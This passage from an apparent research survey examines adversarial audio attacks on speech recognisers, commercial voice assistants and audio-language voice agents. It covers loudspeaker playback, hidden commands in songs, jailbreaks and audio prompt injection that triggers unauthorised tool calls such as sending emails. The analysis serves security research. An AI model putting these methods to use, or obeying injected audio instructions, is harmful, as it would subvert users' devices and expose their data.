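where $d$ is the delay between the start of the speech and the start of the perturbation. The attacker does not know the words in $x$ in advance, cannot choose $d$ exactly, and has to deal with two room responses instead of one. An attack that overlaps a user's request to a voice agent faces the same difficulties.

Two separate paths also make the loudness harder to control. If someone speaks half a metre from a microphone and the loudspeaker stands 2 metres away, the loudspeaker's direct sound loses 12 decibels more than the voice's before reaching the microphone. For the perturbation to arrive 20 decibels below the voice, the loudspeaker has to play it only 8 decibels below the person's speech. Anyone near the loudspeaker will then hear the perturbation much more clearly than the signal-to-noise ratio at the microphone suggests. The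 ratio also changes if the person turns away or steps back.

The universal attack on X-vector addresses only part of this. Its designers describe playing the perturbation from a hidden loudspeaker near the victim, but their simulation adds the perturbation to the voice and then applies a single room response to the sum, as if both sounds came from the same point. A search for a perturbation suited to the scenario they describe would draw separate room responses for the voice and the loudspeaker.

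Their search also starts the perturbation at the same point in every recording. This probably matters less for a system that averages over the utterance than it would for transcription, because the training recordings already put different speech sounds under each part of the perturbation. But if the system starts a new window every 10 milliseconds, a one-second perturbation spans exactly 100 steps, so each repetition lines up with the windows in the same way and the search would cover only one of the possible alignments.

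### Short perturbations that work at any offset

Li, Wu and colleagues, in *AdvPulse*, made timing part of the search. They start from the observation that earlier attacks assumed the attacker knew the entire speech input and could line the perturbation up with it. Their perturbations last less than a second, and the search averages over different utterances and over the whole range of delays at which the sound might begin. Leaving out the room effects and the penalty on audible changes, the problem has the form

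$$\min_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,d}\Big[\ell\big(f(x+\delta_d),\,y\big)\Big],$$

where $\delta_d$ is the perturbation delayed by $d$, and $y$ is the result the attacker wants. This is expectation over transformation again, with utterances and delays in place of rooms, so the search favours a perturbation that has a similar effect wherever it falls.

A short perturbation is easier to time against live speech than a long one. If a person speaks for two seconds, a half-second perturbation can start at any point in the first 1.5 seconds and still fall entirely within the speech. A perturbation as long as the utterance has to start at the same moment as the speech to overlap it completely.

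However, a short perturbation affects less of the utterance. In a four-second sentence, a half-second perturbation covers one-eighth of the windows, so it has to change the features in those windows about eight times as much as a continuous perturbation would to shift the mean features equally far. That makes the sound harder to hide as faint noise, and Li and colleagues instead shape it to resemble an environmental sound. A listener may then hear it without connecting it to the device.

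Timing is less of a problem when the attacker is the person talking. *Attack on Practical Speaker Verification System using universal adversarial perturbations* (2021) considers a system that displays a new text at each login and asks the user to read it. The attacker cannot record the right words in advance, and software that detects replayed speech would easily reject a recording. The attacker therefore reads the text aloud while a loudspeaker plays the perturbation as a separate sound, and the system mistakes the attacker for the target.

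The system checks the words as well as the voice, so a perturbation that makes the voice match but garbles the text would still fail. The researchers used a two-step search to find one that works regardless of the text and has little effect on its transcription. The difference between recognising speakers and recognising words helps the attacker, because a steady change in a voice's timbre can shift the identity score while leaving the words intelligible to a speech recogniser.

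### Shielding speech from transcription

Some researchers use the same techniques to protect conversations from automatic eavesdropping. An untargeted attack is enough for this purpose. Rooms and playback equipment cause the same problems as in other attacks, but the success rate must be higher because the attack has to prevent nearly every sentence from being recognized correctly, while an attack on a smart speaker may need only one command to work.

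AudioShield, the system that *Whispering Under the Eaves* presents, avoids the problem of two acoustic paths by replacing the speaker's voice. One neural network converts the speech into a compact numerical description, AudioShield adds a precomputed change to it, and another network turns the result back into speech. AudioShield sends this new speech to a calling app through a virtual microphone. In its main use, it protects calls from digital interception, where the altered speech does not have to cross a room to reach the eavesdropper. It could not hide a conversation from a microphone in the same room, which would pick up the original voices.

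The researchers optimised the change on DeepSpeech2, an open recogniser, and tested it on systems whose parameters they did not use. During the search they aimed for a fixed phrase such as "open the door", but in the tests they counted any transcript with a character error rate of at least 50% as a success. Character error rate is like word error rate but counts characters. With direct input, the attack succeeded 78% to 91% of the time against transcription services from Google, Amazon, iFlytek and Alibaba. These services got fewer than 5% of the words wrong in unaltered speech.

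For playback, the researchers added the measured room responses to the search and targeted the voice assistants Google Assistant, Amazon Alexa and Apple Siri. The average success rate over the air was 69%, compared with 82% on the four transcription services. This drop can't be attributed to the room alone because the recognisers were also different.

Protection that works 69% of the time would often leave something readable. If each sentence has an independent 69% chance of being protected, the chance that ten sentences are all protected is about 2%. The 50% threshold is also a weak guarantee of privacy, since a transcript with half its characters wrong may still contain a name or an address. In one published example, iFlytek transcribed "I decided it is going to be William" as "no I have it is going to be all you", which removes the name but keeps most of the sentence's structure.

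AudioShield also achieved 87.5% in a separate end-to-end test of real-time use. The network that alters the speech took 876 milliseconds to run in the researchers' comparison of candidate models, a delay that people would notice in a phone call.

### Predicting speech that nobody has spoken yet

To disrupt a microphone in the room, a protector has to play sound over the live voice. A perturbation computed from what someone has just said arrives too late, because the person is already saying something else. Chiquier, Mao and Vondrick (2021), in *Real-Time Neural Voice Camouflage*, therefore trained a system to predict which perturbation will be most effective a moment later. They report that, under real-time constraints, it disrupted DeepSpeech 3.9 times as much as the methods they compared it with, measured by word error rate, and that it works over physical distances in realistic environments.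 The factor of 3.9 is relative to those other methods, so it can't be used on its own to work out what share of the words a recogniser would get wrong in a room.

Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing the Unspoken*, add a language model to this approach. Their system records and transcribes the first one to four seconds of an utterance, then uses Llama 3 8B, an openly available language model, to predict the next words. A neural network combines the recorded sound, the transcript and the prediction to generate a perturbation for a three-second stretch of the speech that follows. The researchers assume that the system gets no new information once the perturbation starts, because the perturbation would also interfere with its own recording.

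They tested all this digitally, adding the perturbation to recordings at a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 decibels and feeding the result to Wav2Vec2, and left over-the-air tests to future work. The best result was a word error rate of 35.6%, compared with about 2% for clean speech. That result assumes the perturbation is ready the instant the system stops listening, but generating one took 0.6 seconds on average. The table gives average word error rates over the four listening times. Its figures for Chiquier and colleagues' method come from Xie and colleagues' reimplementation.

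| Delay before the perturbation | With transcript and prediction | Same network, sound only | Chiquier and colleagues' method, rebuilt | One fixed perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9% | 15.6% | 6.1% | 13.8% |
| 0.5 s | 19.2% | 17.1% | 5.0% | 13.9% |
| 1 s | 17.0% | 14.2% | 6.4% | 12.2% |

A realistic delay removes most of the benefit of using text. The language model improves on the sound-only version by two or three percentage points, and the whole system beats a fixed, precomputed perturbation by about five points. More than four words in five are still recognized correctly, too many for anyone relying on the system for privacy.

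It is also unclear why the predicted text helps. When the researchers replaced it with the recogniser's own transcript of the upcoming words, the attack usually became weaker, falling from 35.6% to 23.5% at the best setting. If the benefit came from knowing what the person would say, a nearly perfect prediction should have helped more. Xie and colleagues conclude that the prediction does not have to match the speech, but this does not explain how it helps the network.

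At the best setting, their offline attacker, a conventional gradient search with access to the whole recording, reached only 17.0%, compared with 35.6% for the real-time system. An attacker with the whole recording could always use the perturbation that the real-time system generates, so a thorough search would reach at least 35.6%. The 17.0% therefore reflects a limited search and is not an upper bound on what access to the whole recording allows.

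The digital test leaves out the two acoustic paths that playback would add. It also scales each perturbation to the actual loudness of the speech it covers, but a system in a room would have to estimate that loudness before the person speaks.

The choice of recogniser may matter more than the room. Perturbations that Xie and colleagues computed for Wav2Vec2 raised the word error rate of HuBERT, a recogniser with a similar design, to as much as 19%. On Whisper-small, every variant they tried left the error rate within about 1.5 percentage points of the 4% for clean speech. AudioShield did much better on a larger version of Whisper, with a success rate of 85% for direct input, but it rebuilds the entire voice instead of adding a faint sound to it. A protector who can only add sound has to defeat whichever recogniser the eavesdropper chooses, and an eavesdropper who keeps the recording can try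 a different recogniser later.

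## Tests on commercial voice assistants

An attacker cannot choose the recogniser in somebody's smart speaker and usually knows little about how it works. In most of the laboratory tests, the researchers had the model's parameters, which makers of commercial assistants keep secret. Researchers have still made assistants from Google, Amazon, Apple and Microsoft obey adversarial audio, in some studies with every command they tried. But the loudspeaker usually stood within half a metre of the device, and a command could count as a success if it worked once or twice in as many as 30 plays.

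### What changes with a sold product

An attacker without the recogniser's parameters can use the transcription services that many makers of assistants sell to software developers. These services take an audio file through a programming interface and return text, sometimes with a confidence score. Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *Devil's Whisper*, assume that a company's online service and its assistant use the same or similar recognisers, and that an attacker can therefore prepare clips using the service and play them to the assistant.

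Each query to such a service costs money, and a company can notice thousands of nearly identical uploads. Trial and error on the device itself is even slower. At ten seconds per attempt, including the assistant's reply, 30,000 attempts take more than 80 hours.

A voice assistant ignores most of what it hears until it detects a wake word such as "Alexa". A small model on the device usually detects the wake word, and a larger one, often on a company server, transcribes the command that follows. An attacker who hides both the wake word and the command in one clip has to fool both models. If the clip fools each model 70% of the time, and the outcomes are independent, the attack works 49% of the time. An attacker who leaves out the wake word has to wait until somebody else wakes the device.

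How the device combines the signals from its microphones and processes the sound is also hidden, and the company can change this processing or the recogniser without telling customers.

### From distorted commands to silenced wake words

Early tests on phones used commands that people could hear but not understand. Vaidya and colleagues reduced a spoken command to the acoustic features a speech recogniser extracts, then rebuilt a sound from those features alone. Google Now, the assistant on Android phones at the time, still carried out the command. Carlini and colleagues improved the method in *Hidden Voice Commands* (2016) and made it work with background noise.

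*Did you hear that?* (2018) does not count these sounds as adversarial examples, because an adversarial example should sound like an ordinary recording, and garbled noise can make a listener suspicious. The experiments still showed that an attacker needs no access to a product's recogniser if the sound keeps the features that recognisers generally rely on.

*Adversarial Music* (Li and colleagues, 2019) aimed instead to stop Alexa from detecting its wake word while music was playing. This is easier than producing a command, because the detector only has to miss one short word. It is also less useful to an attacker, because an assistant that doesn't wake up won't carry out any commands.

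### *Devil's Whisper*

Chen, Yuan and colleagues hid complete commands, including the wake word, in songs. Their method relies on transfer, where a perturbation computed on one model sometimes works on another trained for the same task. Transfer between speech recognisers is weak. Clips computed using just a version of Kaldi worked for only 10 of 40 commands on four assistants.

The researchers therefore trained a second, much smaller model to imitate each company's recogniser on a few phrases. They generated the commands with synthetic voices, varied the speed and background noise, and sent the recordings to the company's online service. Services differ in which variants they still transcribe correctly, so the transcriptions provided some information about each recogniser. About 1,500 queries were enough. The search for a perturbation then alternated between Kaldi, which supplied the general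 features of the command, and the small model, which adjusted them to the target.

By itself, the imitation produced a working clip for only one of four commands on Google's online service, even with 5,100 queries, and that clip failed on Google Home.

The table gives the combined method's results in October 2019 for ten commands per assistant. The last column is calculated from the published counts, which cover 30 plays of each successful command.

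| Assistant | Commands, online service | Commands, loudspeaker | Plays that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Assistant (phone) | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 40% |
| Google Home Mini | 10 of 10 (same service) | 9 of 10 | 69% |
| Microsoft Cortana (phone) | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 49% |
| Amazon Echo | 4 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 59% |

The researchers report that 98% of commands succeeded over the air. That figure includes ten sentences that they played, recorded on a phone and uploaded to IBM's transcription service, because IBM sold no assistant. On the four assistants, 39 of 40 commands succeeded. A command counted as a success if the device carried it out at least twice in no more than 30 plays. A clip with a 10% chance of working on each play has an 82% chance of meeting that standard. Across the four assistants, successful clips worked on 54% of plays on average.

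Success rates for single commands ranged from 4 of 30 plays to all 30. Some of this variation came from the equipment. The "play music" clips for Google Assistant and Google Home have the same signal-to-noise ratio, 11.62 decibels, so they are probably the same clip. It worked in 8 of 30 plays against Google Assistant on an iPhone and 28 of 30 against the Google Home smart speaker. For "open YouTube", the counts were 4 and 22. The two tests also used different models of JBL portable loudspeaker, so the receiving device may not be the only cause of the difference.

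The tests took place in two small meeting rooms. The loudspeaker stood 5 to 50 centimetres from the target, or up to 2 metres from the Echo, and played at 65 to 75 decibels against background noise of about 50 decibels. The published counts are not broken down by distance.

An attacker could skip the optimisation and mix a quiet synthetic voice into a song. Chen, Yuan and colleagues tested this with eight commands, playing each clip ten times from 5 to 15 centimetres away. Their optimised clips worked in 46 of 80 plays. Plain mixtures with the voice at about the same level worked in only nine, all for "take a picture", a command for which the optimised clip worked five times. The researchers had to raise the voice relative to the song by nearly 8 decibels on average, or about six times the power, to give the plain mixtures a similar overall success rate, so the optimisation does much more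 than make a spoken command quieter.

*CommanderSong*'s clips, which Yuan and colleagues had computed for Kaldi, never worked on any of the assistants.

### Later attacks, with and without queries

Companies can block attacks that depend on confidence scores by hiding the scores from customers. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack, Occam, that needs only the final text. It divides the recording's samples into groups, tries many random changes to each group and builds on those that bring the clip closer to the attacker's goal. Occam succeeded with every clip on services from Google, Microsoft, Alibaba, Tencent and iFlytek, but it took about 30,000 queries. The researchers attacked these services digitally and did not use the method through a loudspeaker.

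A variant of Occam designed for voice assistants makes no queries. It uses a local model to find the parts of a spoken command that matter most for recognition and blends them into the carrier audio. Played to Siri, Cortana, Google Assistant, Amazon Echo and an iFlytek assistant, it succeeded 52% of the time on average. The difference between this rate and Occam's 100% does not measure how much playback reduces success, because the two attacks are different.

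*PhantomSound* (2023) instead reduced the number of queries by injecting short speech sounds into the audio. It needed about 300 queries (five minutes) to cause some error and about 1,500 (25 minutes) to produce a chosen output. The paper reports successful over-the-air attacks on five commercial devices.

Other researchers relied less on faint noise and more on changing the speech itself. KENKU (2023) makes the acoustic features of the carrier resemble those of the spoken command while keeping the perturbation small. SMACK (2023) alters the rhythm and intonation of a spoken sentence, and ALIF (2024) alters the linguistic features from which a speech synthesiser generates a voice.

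Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, also made no queries while preparing their clips. They began with a synthetic recording of the command and searched for the lowest volume, and the best moment in a song, at which four public recognisers would all still transcribe it. They then refined this quiet voice on all four models. They tested ten commands on each target and repeated some of the older attacks for comparison:

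| Attack | Four online services | Siri (iPhone 13) | Alexa (Echo Dot) | SNR of played clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner's method | 0 of 40 | not played | not played | – |
| Occam, about 30,000 queries | 40 of 40 | not played | not played | – |
| Query-free variant of Occam | not tested | 4 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 8.4 dB |
| KENKU | 27 of 40 | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 12.7 dB |
| Fang and colleagues' method | 40 of 40 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 15.8 dB |

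The results for the query-free variant are close to the 52% that Zheng and colleagues reported three years earlier. KENKU failed with all ten commands on Alibaba's service, and Fang and colleagues suggest that an update may be the reason.

Every command succeeded in their own over-the-air test, but they counted a command as successful if any of its ten clips worked in up to three plays. The loudspeaker stood about 10 centimetres from the device in a quiet office. On average, 6.6 of the ten clips worked at least once. If all the clips were equally good and the plays independent, a single play would succeed about 30% of the time. The listed commands, such as "call my wife", contain no wake word, so something else presumably had to wake the assistant.

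The perturbations that worked over the air were also louder. They had about four times the power of those fed directly to the online services, where the signal-to-noise ratio averaged 21.9 decibels.

An assistant may check who is speaking as well as what was said. *Pushing the Practicality of Black-Box Audio Attacks against Speaker Recognition Models* reports success rates of 48% to 58% for clips played to an Apple HomePod, an Amazon Echo and a Google Home. Its digital tests had success rates of 46% to 81%, but they used open-source models, so here too the difference does not isolate the effect of playback.

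### When a device is easier to fool than its online service

Chen, Yuan and colleagues found that clips worked better on Amazon's products through a loudspeaker than through a programming interface, even though playback only adds distortion. Ten commands succeeded on the Echo, compared with four on the online service. The service also failed on some plain synthetic recordings of the commands, which the Echo always understood. Similarly, clips computed on Kaldi alone failed for all ten commands on the Google service designed for short commands, but worked for four on each of the two Google assistants.

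The researchers suggest that Amazon uses different models for its two products, or that the Echo accepts a command on weaker evidence. The second explanation makes sense because people use the Echo mostly for short requests. If a sound resembles both "turn off the light" and music, the command is a reasonable guess for a smart speaker, but a transcription service has to allow for almost any sentence. The two tests also define success differently, since an online service has to return the right words, while a device only has to carry out the right action.

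Therefore, neither an attacker nor a company that tests only its online service can rely on that service to predict what the device will do. For the same reason, a high success rate on an assistant does not show that the perturbation came through the room intact.

### Why these attacks do without simulated rooms

Fang and colleagues describe no step that simulates a room, and the search in *Devil's Whisper* does not simulate one either. Both methods add random noise during the search, but noise was a poor substitute for room responses in Yakura and Sakuma's test.

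A possible explanation is that an unknown recogniser poses much the same problem as an unknown room, because the attacker has to find a perturbation that still works after a transformation that nobody can calculate in advance. Attackers can prepare for both by averaging. In the simplest version, they minimise the average loss over $K$ different models,

$$\min_{\delta}\;\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ell_k\big(f_k(x+\delta),\,y\big),$$

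where $f_k$ is one of the models and $\ell_k$ its loss. Details that help with only one model tend to cancel, just as details that suit one room do. What remains should be the features that all the models use to recognise the command, such as the main frequencies of its vowels and their timing. Those features also survive reverberation, since a recogniser that depended on fragile ones would fail in ordinary rooms. The drawback is that people rely on many of the same features, so the perturbation should also be easier to hear.

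The results support the first half of this argument, about transfer between models. Carlini and Wagner's clips, which were tuned to a single model, failed on every online service and also failed when played through a loudspeaker. With direct input, Fang and colleagues' attack had a success rate of 81% using one public model, 99% using two, and 100% using four. The perturbations were also 5 decibels louder with one model than with four.

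The evidence about rooms is much weaker because the loudspeakers stood so close to the targets. Chen, Yuan and colleagues used rooms of about 48 and 80 cubic metres. If the reverberation time was half a second, the critical distance was between 0.55 and 0.7 metres, so in most of their playbacks the direct sound was stronger than all the reflections together. At 10 centimetres, the distance in Fang and colleagues' test, the direct sound would be about 30 times as strong as the reflections in the smaller of these rooms. Under such conditions an attack hardly needs to withstand reverberation, and the main distortion comes from the equipment and the device's own processing.

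The best evidence that such a clip can work despite a room's reflections is a single command, "Echo, turn off the light", which worked from 2 metres away. At that distance the reflections would carry roughly ten times the energy of the direct sound. Chen, Yuan and colleagues do not say how many plays worked at that distance. Comparing the same clips with clips optimised over simulated rooms, at several distances, would show whether using features that transfer between models can replace optimising over room responses.

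The prediction about audibility holds only in part. On their demonstration page for *Devil's Whisper*, the researchers warn that the hidden commands become easier to understand once a listener knows them, which is expected if the perturbation contains real features of speech. But Fang and colleagues played three attacks to Siri and Alexa, and their own was both the most successful and the quietest, even though it started from a recording of a voice. Listeners reported background speech much less often in its clips than in KENKU's. Apparently, a perturbation can keep enough of a command for a recogniser while losing most of what makes it sound like speech, at least when a song covers it.

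Success also depended on the command. "Play music" worked with all three attacks on both assistants, while "send a text", the command listeners found hardest to notice, worked only with Fang and colleagues' method. Fang and colleagues point out that vowels carry more energy than consonants, so a phrase with weak vowels may be hard for both people and machines to pick out of a song. But the pattern isn't consistent, since the query-free variant of Occam also failed with "open the door", which listeners noticed most easily.

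### Results that expire

In January 2019, Chen, Yuan and colleagues played seven of their clips to Siri, which had no online service that they could imitate. All seven worked, including six from the attacks on Google's and Amazon's recognisers. From July 2019, the clips no longer worked. The researchers then tried eight plain mixtures of a song and a synthetic voice, and only one worked. They concluded that Apple may have changed Siri to ignore speech over music, which would block the attack without detecting adversarial audio.

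A published attack can also succeed less often when other people repeat it. Zheng and colleagues ran the *Devil's Whisper* method on five online services and succeeded about half the time, whereas its designers had succeeded with every command on most of the services they tested. The two results are not fully comparable, because three of the five services returned no confidence scores and Zheng and colleagues had to run the method without them.

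The rates from 2019, 2021 and 2024 therefore apply to the software on those devices at the time of testing. Companies have since begun to build assistants on audio-language models. *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions* (Wang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that handle some requests on the device and send others to a server, and methods that keep adapting a model to its user after installation. Two identical devices could then respond differently to the same clip.

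Chen, Yuan and colleagues reported the software versions of the Google, Microsoft and Amazon assistants they attacked, so later researchers can at least check whether that software has changed. For Siri they gave only the phone models, and they could not find version numbers for the online services they had used to prepare the clips.

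## Tests on audio-language models and voice agents

A speech recogniser only outputs words, and separate software acts on them, whereas an audio-language model interprets the sound and composes the response itself. A voice agent is an assistant built on such a model, with access to tools such as web search or email. To use a tool, the model writes a line of structured text called a tool call, which ordinary software carries out. An attacker who can steer the model's text can therefore also trigger actions.

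Researchers report high success rates for attacks on these models, but some of the rates come from uploaded files, and many of the clips played through loudspeakers contained audible speech.

### From a transcript to a response

Some assistants still chain together a speech recogniser, a text-only language model and a speech synthesiser. To attack one of these, it is enough to control the transcript. In an end-to-end model, an encoder, often taken from Whisper, turns the sound into a series of vectors that the language model processes alongside any text. Some end-to-end models also replace each vector with the nearest entry in a fixed list. Neither design produces a transcript along the way, so an attacker can optimise for the response directly:

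$$\min_{\delta}\; \ell\big(f(c,\,x+\delta),\,y\big).$$

Here $c$ is the rest of the conversation, including the user's request, and $y$ is the opening of the response that the attacker wants. The model writes text one piece at a time, each depending on the earlier ones, so the attacker can specify just the opening and rely on the model to continue in the same direction.

An audio-language model's response is harder to predict than a speech recognizer's transcript. The same clip can have different effects after different requests, and it can produce different responses even after the same request because many models choose at random among likely continuations. Depending on the test, an attack can count as successful if the model produces a fixed phrase, gives an answer that its safety training should have prevented (a jailbreak), or writes a tool call correctly.

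### Playing AudioJailbreak in a real room

In *AUDIOJAILBREAK*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2025) considered two kinds of attacker. One controls everything the model hears and wants a forbidden answer. The other is a third party who plays a clip just after a user finishes speaking. In the main tests, this attacker wanted the model to reply with a fixed refusal, which disrupts the service but causes no other harm.

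Playing the adversarial clip after the user stops speaking largely avoids overlap between the two sounds. The researchers built equipment that detects the end of a request and starts the clip 25 milliseconds later on average. With direct input, delays of up to 100 milliseconds made almost no difference.

The playback tests took place in a room measuring 10 by 4 by 3.5 metres, with noise from an air conditioner, a clock, traffic and people talking outside. A Xiaodu smart speaker played the attack and an iPhone 15 Plus recorded it. In the third-party tests, another smart speaker played the user's request. The recordings then went to Qwen-Audio, an open model. The table shows the share of requests for which the attack worked at least once in ten trials.

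| Setting | Distance to phone | Search with room responses | Search without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker controls all the sound | 2 m | 88% | Much lower |
| Third party, loudspeakers on opposite sides of the phone | 1 m each | 100% | 0% |
| Third party, loudspeakers on the same side, 60 degrees apart | 1 m each | 70% | 0% |

The attack always failed without room responses in the search, but often succeeded once they were added. Rearranging the loudspeakers lowered the success rate by 30 percentage points, even though their distance from the phone stayed the same.

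The researchers also tested the third-party attack on eight open models at three distances, with the loudspeakers on opposite sides. The averages in this table are calculated from their published figures.

| Distance | Trials that worked, average | Requests with at least one success, average | Qwen-Audio: trials | Qwen-Audio: requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 78% | 99% | 70% | 100% |
| 2 m | 60% | 81% | 40% | 40% |
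| 3 m | 37% | 60% | 22% | 30% |

Repetition helped less than one might expect against Qwen-Audio. If every request had the same 22% chance per trial at 3 metres, about 92% would succeed at least once in ten trials. Only 30% did, so the attack must have worked repeatedly with some requests and never with the other 70%. At 2 metres, the success rate per trial equals the share of requests that succeeded at least once, so each request succeeded either in all ten trials or in none. The researchers ran ten trials because the models' answers vary at random, so these may be ten answers to one recording rather than ten separate playbacks.

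The distances are more demanding than those in most tests on commercial assistants. If the reverberation time was half a second, the critical distance in this room was about 0.95 metres, and at 3 metres the reflections would have had about ten times the energy of the direct sound.

Other conditions favoured the attacker. The phone only made the recordings, and the search used the parameters of the model under attack. Chen, Song and colleagues also left out their methods of hiding the attack, so the clips they played were based on audible spoken instructions. Clips computed on open models succeeded at least once against OpenAI's GPT-4o-Audio for 13% to 34% of requests, depending on the open model used, but the researchers sent those clips as files instead of playing them aloud.

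It is also unclear how much the attacker knew about the user's request in the playback tests, because the researchers do not specify in their account of those tests whether they computed each clip for one request or over several. With direct input, a clip computed for one request almost never worked after a different one, while clips computed over several requests worked at least 73% of the time with new ones.

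### Why a larger perturbation was not enough

In the third-party attack, the perturbation was limited only by the range of values that a sound file can hold, yet clips made without room responses still failed every time. Chen, Song and colleagues conclude that allowing a larger perturbation is not enough for attacks on audio-language models to survive playback, although it often is for attacks on smaller speech models.

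A likely reason is that doubling the perturbation makes it stronger relative to the carrier and background noise but also doubles its reflections, so reverberation smears it just as much as before.

However, the experiment did not test loudness alone. The search allowed very large perturbations, but increasing their size brought little benefit once the clip worked as a file. Amplifying the perturbation in steps and playing each version would test loudness more directly. Yakura and Sakuma did make a short phrase work when played aloud without using room responses, with a perturbation more powerful than the music, though they attacked a speech recogniser.

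The simulation was also incomplete because it added reverberation to the attacker's clip but not to the user's request. In a real room, the request is still fading when the clip begins. With a reverberation time of half a second, the request's level falls by only 12 decibels in the first 100 milliseconds. The clips that succeeded in playback must have worked despite this overlap.

### A phone recording without simulated rooms

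In *I am bad*, Gupta, Khachaturov and Mullins (2025) attacked SALMONN, an open model that accepts sound and text together, with clips that they had not prepared for playback. The attacker types a request that the model would normally refuse and supplies a clip that makes it answer. The researchers played nine of these clips in a quiet place, recorded them with an iPhone 12 and gave the recordings to the model.

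Recording lowered the average success rate from 30.0% to 12.8%, and the most effective clip's rate from 56.7% to 13.4%. It lowered the average more than the other changes tested. Noise-removal software lowered it by 9.4 percentage points and short gaps of silence by 7.2, while a filter that removed the highest and lowest frequencies slightly raised it.

Gupta and colleagues point out that many clips kept a considerable success rate after recording. But unoptimised random noise, fed in directly, also made the model answer 8% of the prompts. The main evaluation set had 60 prompts, so 12.8% is about eight prompts and 8% is about five. Much of the success that remained after recording may therefore have come from the model's general tendency to answer prompts it would normally refuse when it receives unfamiliar sounds. Recording the unaltered carriers or plain noise in the same way would show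 how much the optimisation still contributed.

### A perturbation disguised as reverberation

*Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called AudioHijack. The attacker can alter a recording but cannot see or change what the user asks about it. For example, a user might give an agent a recorded meeting to transcribe, and the altered recording could make the agent send an email instead.

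The attacker does not know the user's request in advance, so AudioHijack averages the loss over many requests, as other attacks average over rooms. On one model, clips computed for a single request succeeded with 18% to 65% of new requests, depending on the attacker's goal, while clips computed over many requests succeeded with more than 77%. The search also includes a term that increases the model's attention to the clip, which is the weight the model gives that part of its input when choosing the next piece of text. This term raised the success rate by 1 to 14 percentage points.

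Some models replace each vector with the nearest entry in a list. A tiny change in the sound usually leaves the nearest entry the same, so it doesn't show which direction the search should take. AudioHijack therefore uses the nearest entry to compute the model's response but a weighted mixture of entries to compute the gradient.

Across 13 models and six kinds of misbehaviour, AudioHijack's average success rates ranged from 79% to 96% with requests that the search had not used. SpeechGPT, whose list has only about 1,000 entries, was much harder to control, with success rates of 15% to 42%. Voxtral-Mini often asked the user for confirmation before sending an email, which reduced the success rate to 59% for an attack that tried to email the user's calendar entries.

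To hide the attack, AudioHijack changes the apparent acoustics of the recording instead of adding noise. It divides the recording into frames of about 0.2 seconds and convolves each frame $x_k$ with its own short impulse response $r_k$ to give the altered frame $\hat{x}_k$:

$$\hat{x}_k=x_k*r_k .$$

Every $r_k$ starts as a measured room response, which the search then adjusts. A penalty keeps the result close to the same recording with natural reverberation, so a listener should hear a slightly echoing recording rather than hiss. For speech, the signal-to-noise ratio was 29.3 decibels, compared with 22.2 for a conventional added perturbation. But the researchers measured the first figure against a reverberated copy, so it leaves out the echo itself, which a listener could notice by comparing the clip with the original.

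A clip that resembles reverberant speech will not necessarily survive real reverberation. A real room would add its own reverberation to the whole clip, carrying sound from each frame into the next, where the attacker has used a different $r_k$. The attack depends on small departures from natural reverberation, about 29 decibels below the speech, and the search includes no test of whether they survive another room. Chen, Wang and colleagues fed the clips to the models as files, not through loudspeakers.

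### Uploaded podcasts and background podcasts

The researchers tested three commercial agents, two from Mistral and one on Microsoft Azure, by sending files through their programming interfaces, so these tests did not involve playback either. The clips came from related open models and had already worked on them, so the results apply to a selected set. The clips triggered unauthorised tool calls in 41% to 65% of trials. The researchers defined the available tools themselves, and they left tests on phones, smart speakers and complete platforms to future work.

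The experiments closely resemble a case in which someone uploads an altered podcast episode and asks an agent to summarise it. The episode's length would matter, because most clips in the study lasted 15 seconds. When the researchers altered 15 seconds of a longer recording to make a small model claim that it could not hear the audio, the success rate fell from 97% for a one-minute recording to 58% for a ten-minute one.

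If the same podcast is playing in the background while someone talks to a phone, the sound passes through a loudspeaker, a room and the phone's processing. The user's voice may cover part of it, and the phone may start listening halfway through the altered passage. AudioHijack's search does not account for any of these effects, so claims that a background podcast could take over a nearby assistant go beyond what Chen, Wang and colleagues tested.

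### Commands played under the user's speech

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Piggybacking on Perception*, tested playback, but most of their attacks use altered speech rather than optimised perturbations. They tried ten ways of delivering a spoken command while the user is talking. Two use very high frequencies or ultrasound. Five distort the command to make it hard for people to understand, and three speed it up, put it in a dialect or translate it into another language. None requires access to the model's parameters.

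The researchers first mixed the commands with users' requests digitally and sent the resulting audio to 11 models. The models had only simulated tools, so they could not take real actions. On average, the models followed the attacker's command in 49% of trials. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the highest rate, at 69.1%.

For the physical tests, the researchers placed a loudspeaker half a metre from the target's microphone and moved it around the device in steps of 15 degrees, repeating each configuration 20 times. The average success rate across models and methods fell from 69% directly in front to 28% at 90 degrees. High-frequency sound travels in a narrower beam than ordinary speech, but this could explain only part of the 41-point drop. If the average counts all ten methods equally, losing both high-frequency attacks completely would lower it by at most 20 points.

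The loudspeaker played the user's request and the attack as a single mixture, so both weakened together as the loudspeaker moved to the side. In the situation Liu and colleagues describe, the user would stay in front of the device while the attacker's loudspeaker stood elsewhere. The attack would then become weaker relative to the user's voice, a disadvantage the test does not cover.

There is less evidence on distance. Attacks generally became less effective farther away, and the decline was clearest for ultrasonic attacks. For commands in a foreign language, Liu and colleagues report one outcome for each of three models at 2, 3, 4 and 5 metres, and 10 of the 12 attacks succeeded. One model resisted the attack at 3 metres but not at 4 or 5, which suggests that chance or small differences in set-up affected the outcomes. They warn against treating these cases as a statistical description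 of long-range attacks.

### Why altered speech survives rooms more easily

A command in another language is still ordinary speech, so it withstands reverberation better than a finely tuned perturbation does. Developers also want their models to understand people across a room, and the tolerance for reverberation that this requires helps attackers who use ordinary speech.

Chen, Song and colleagues compared several attacks in one study. Spoken jailbreaks from an earlier method that adds no perturbation worked about as often when played through the air as when supplied as files. Two earlier attacks that use optimised perturbations, neither of which accounted for room acoustics, did worse in playback than even the version of AudioJailbreak made without room responses, and one of them never succeeded.

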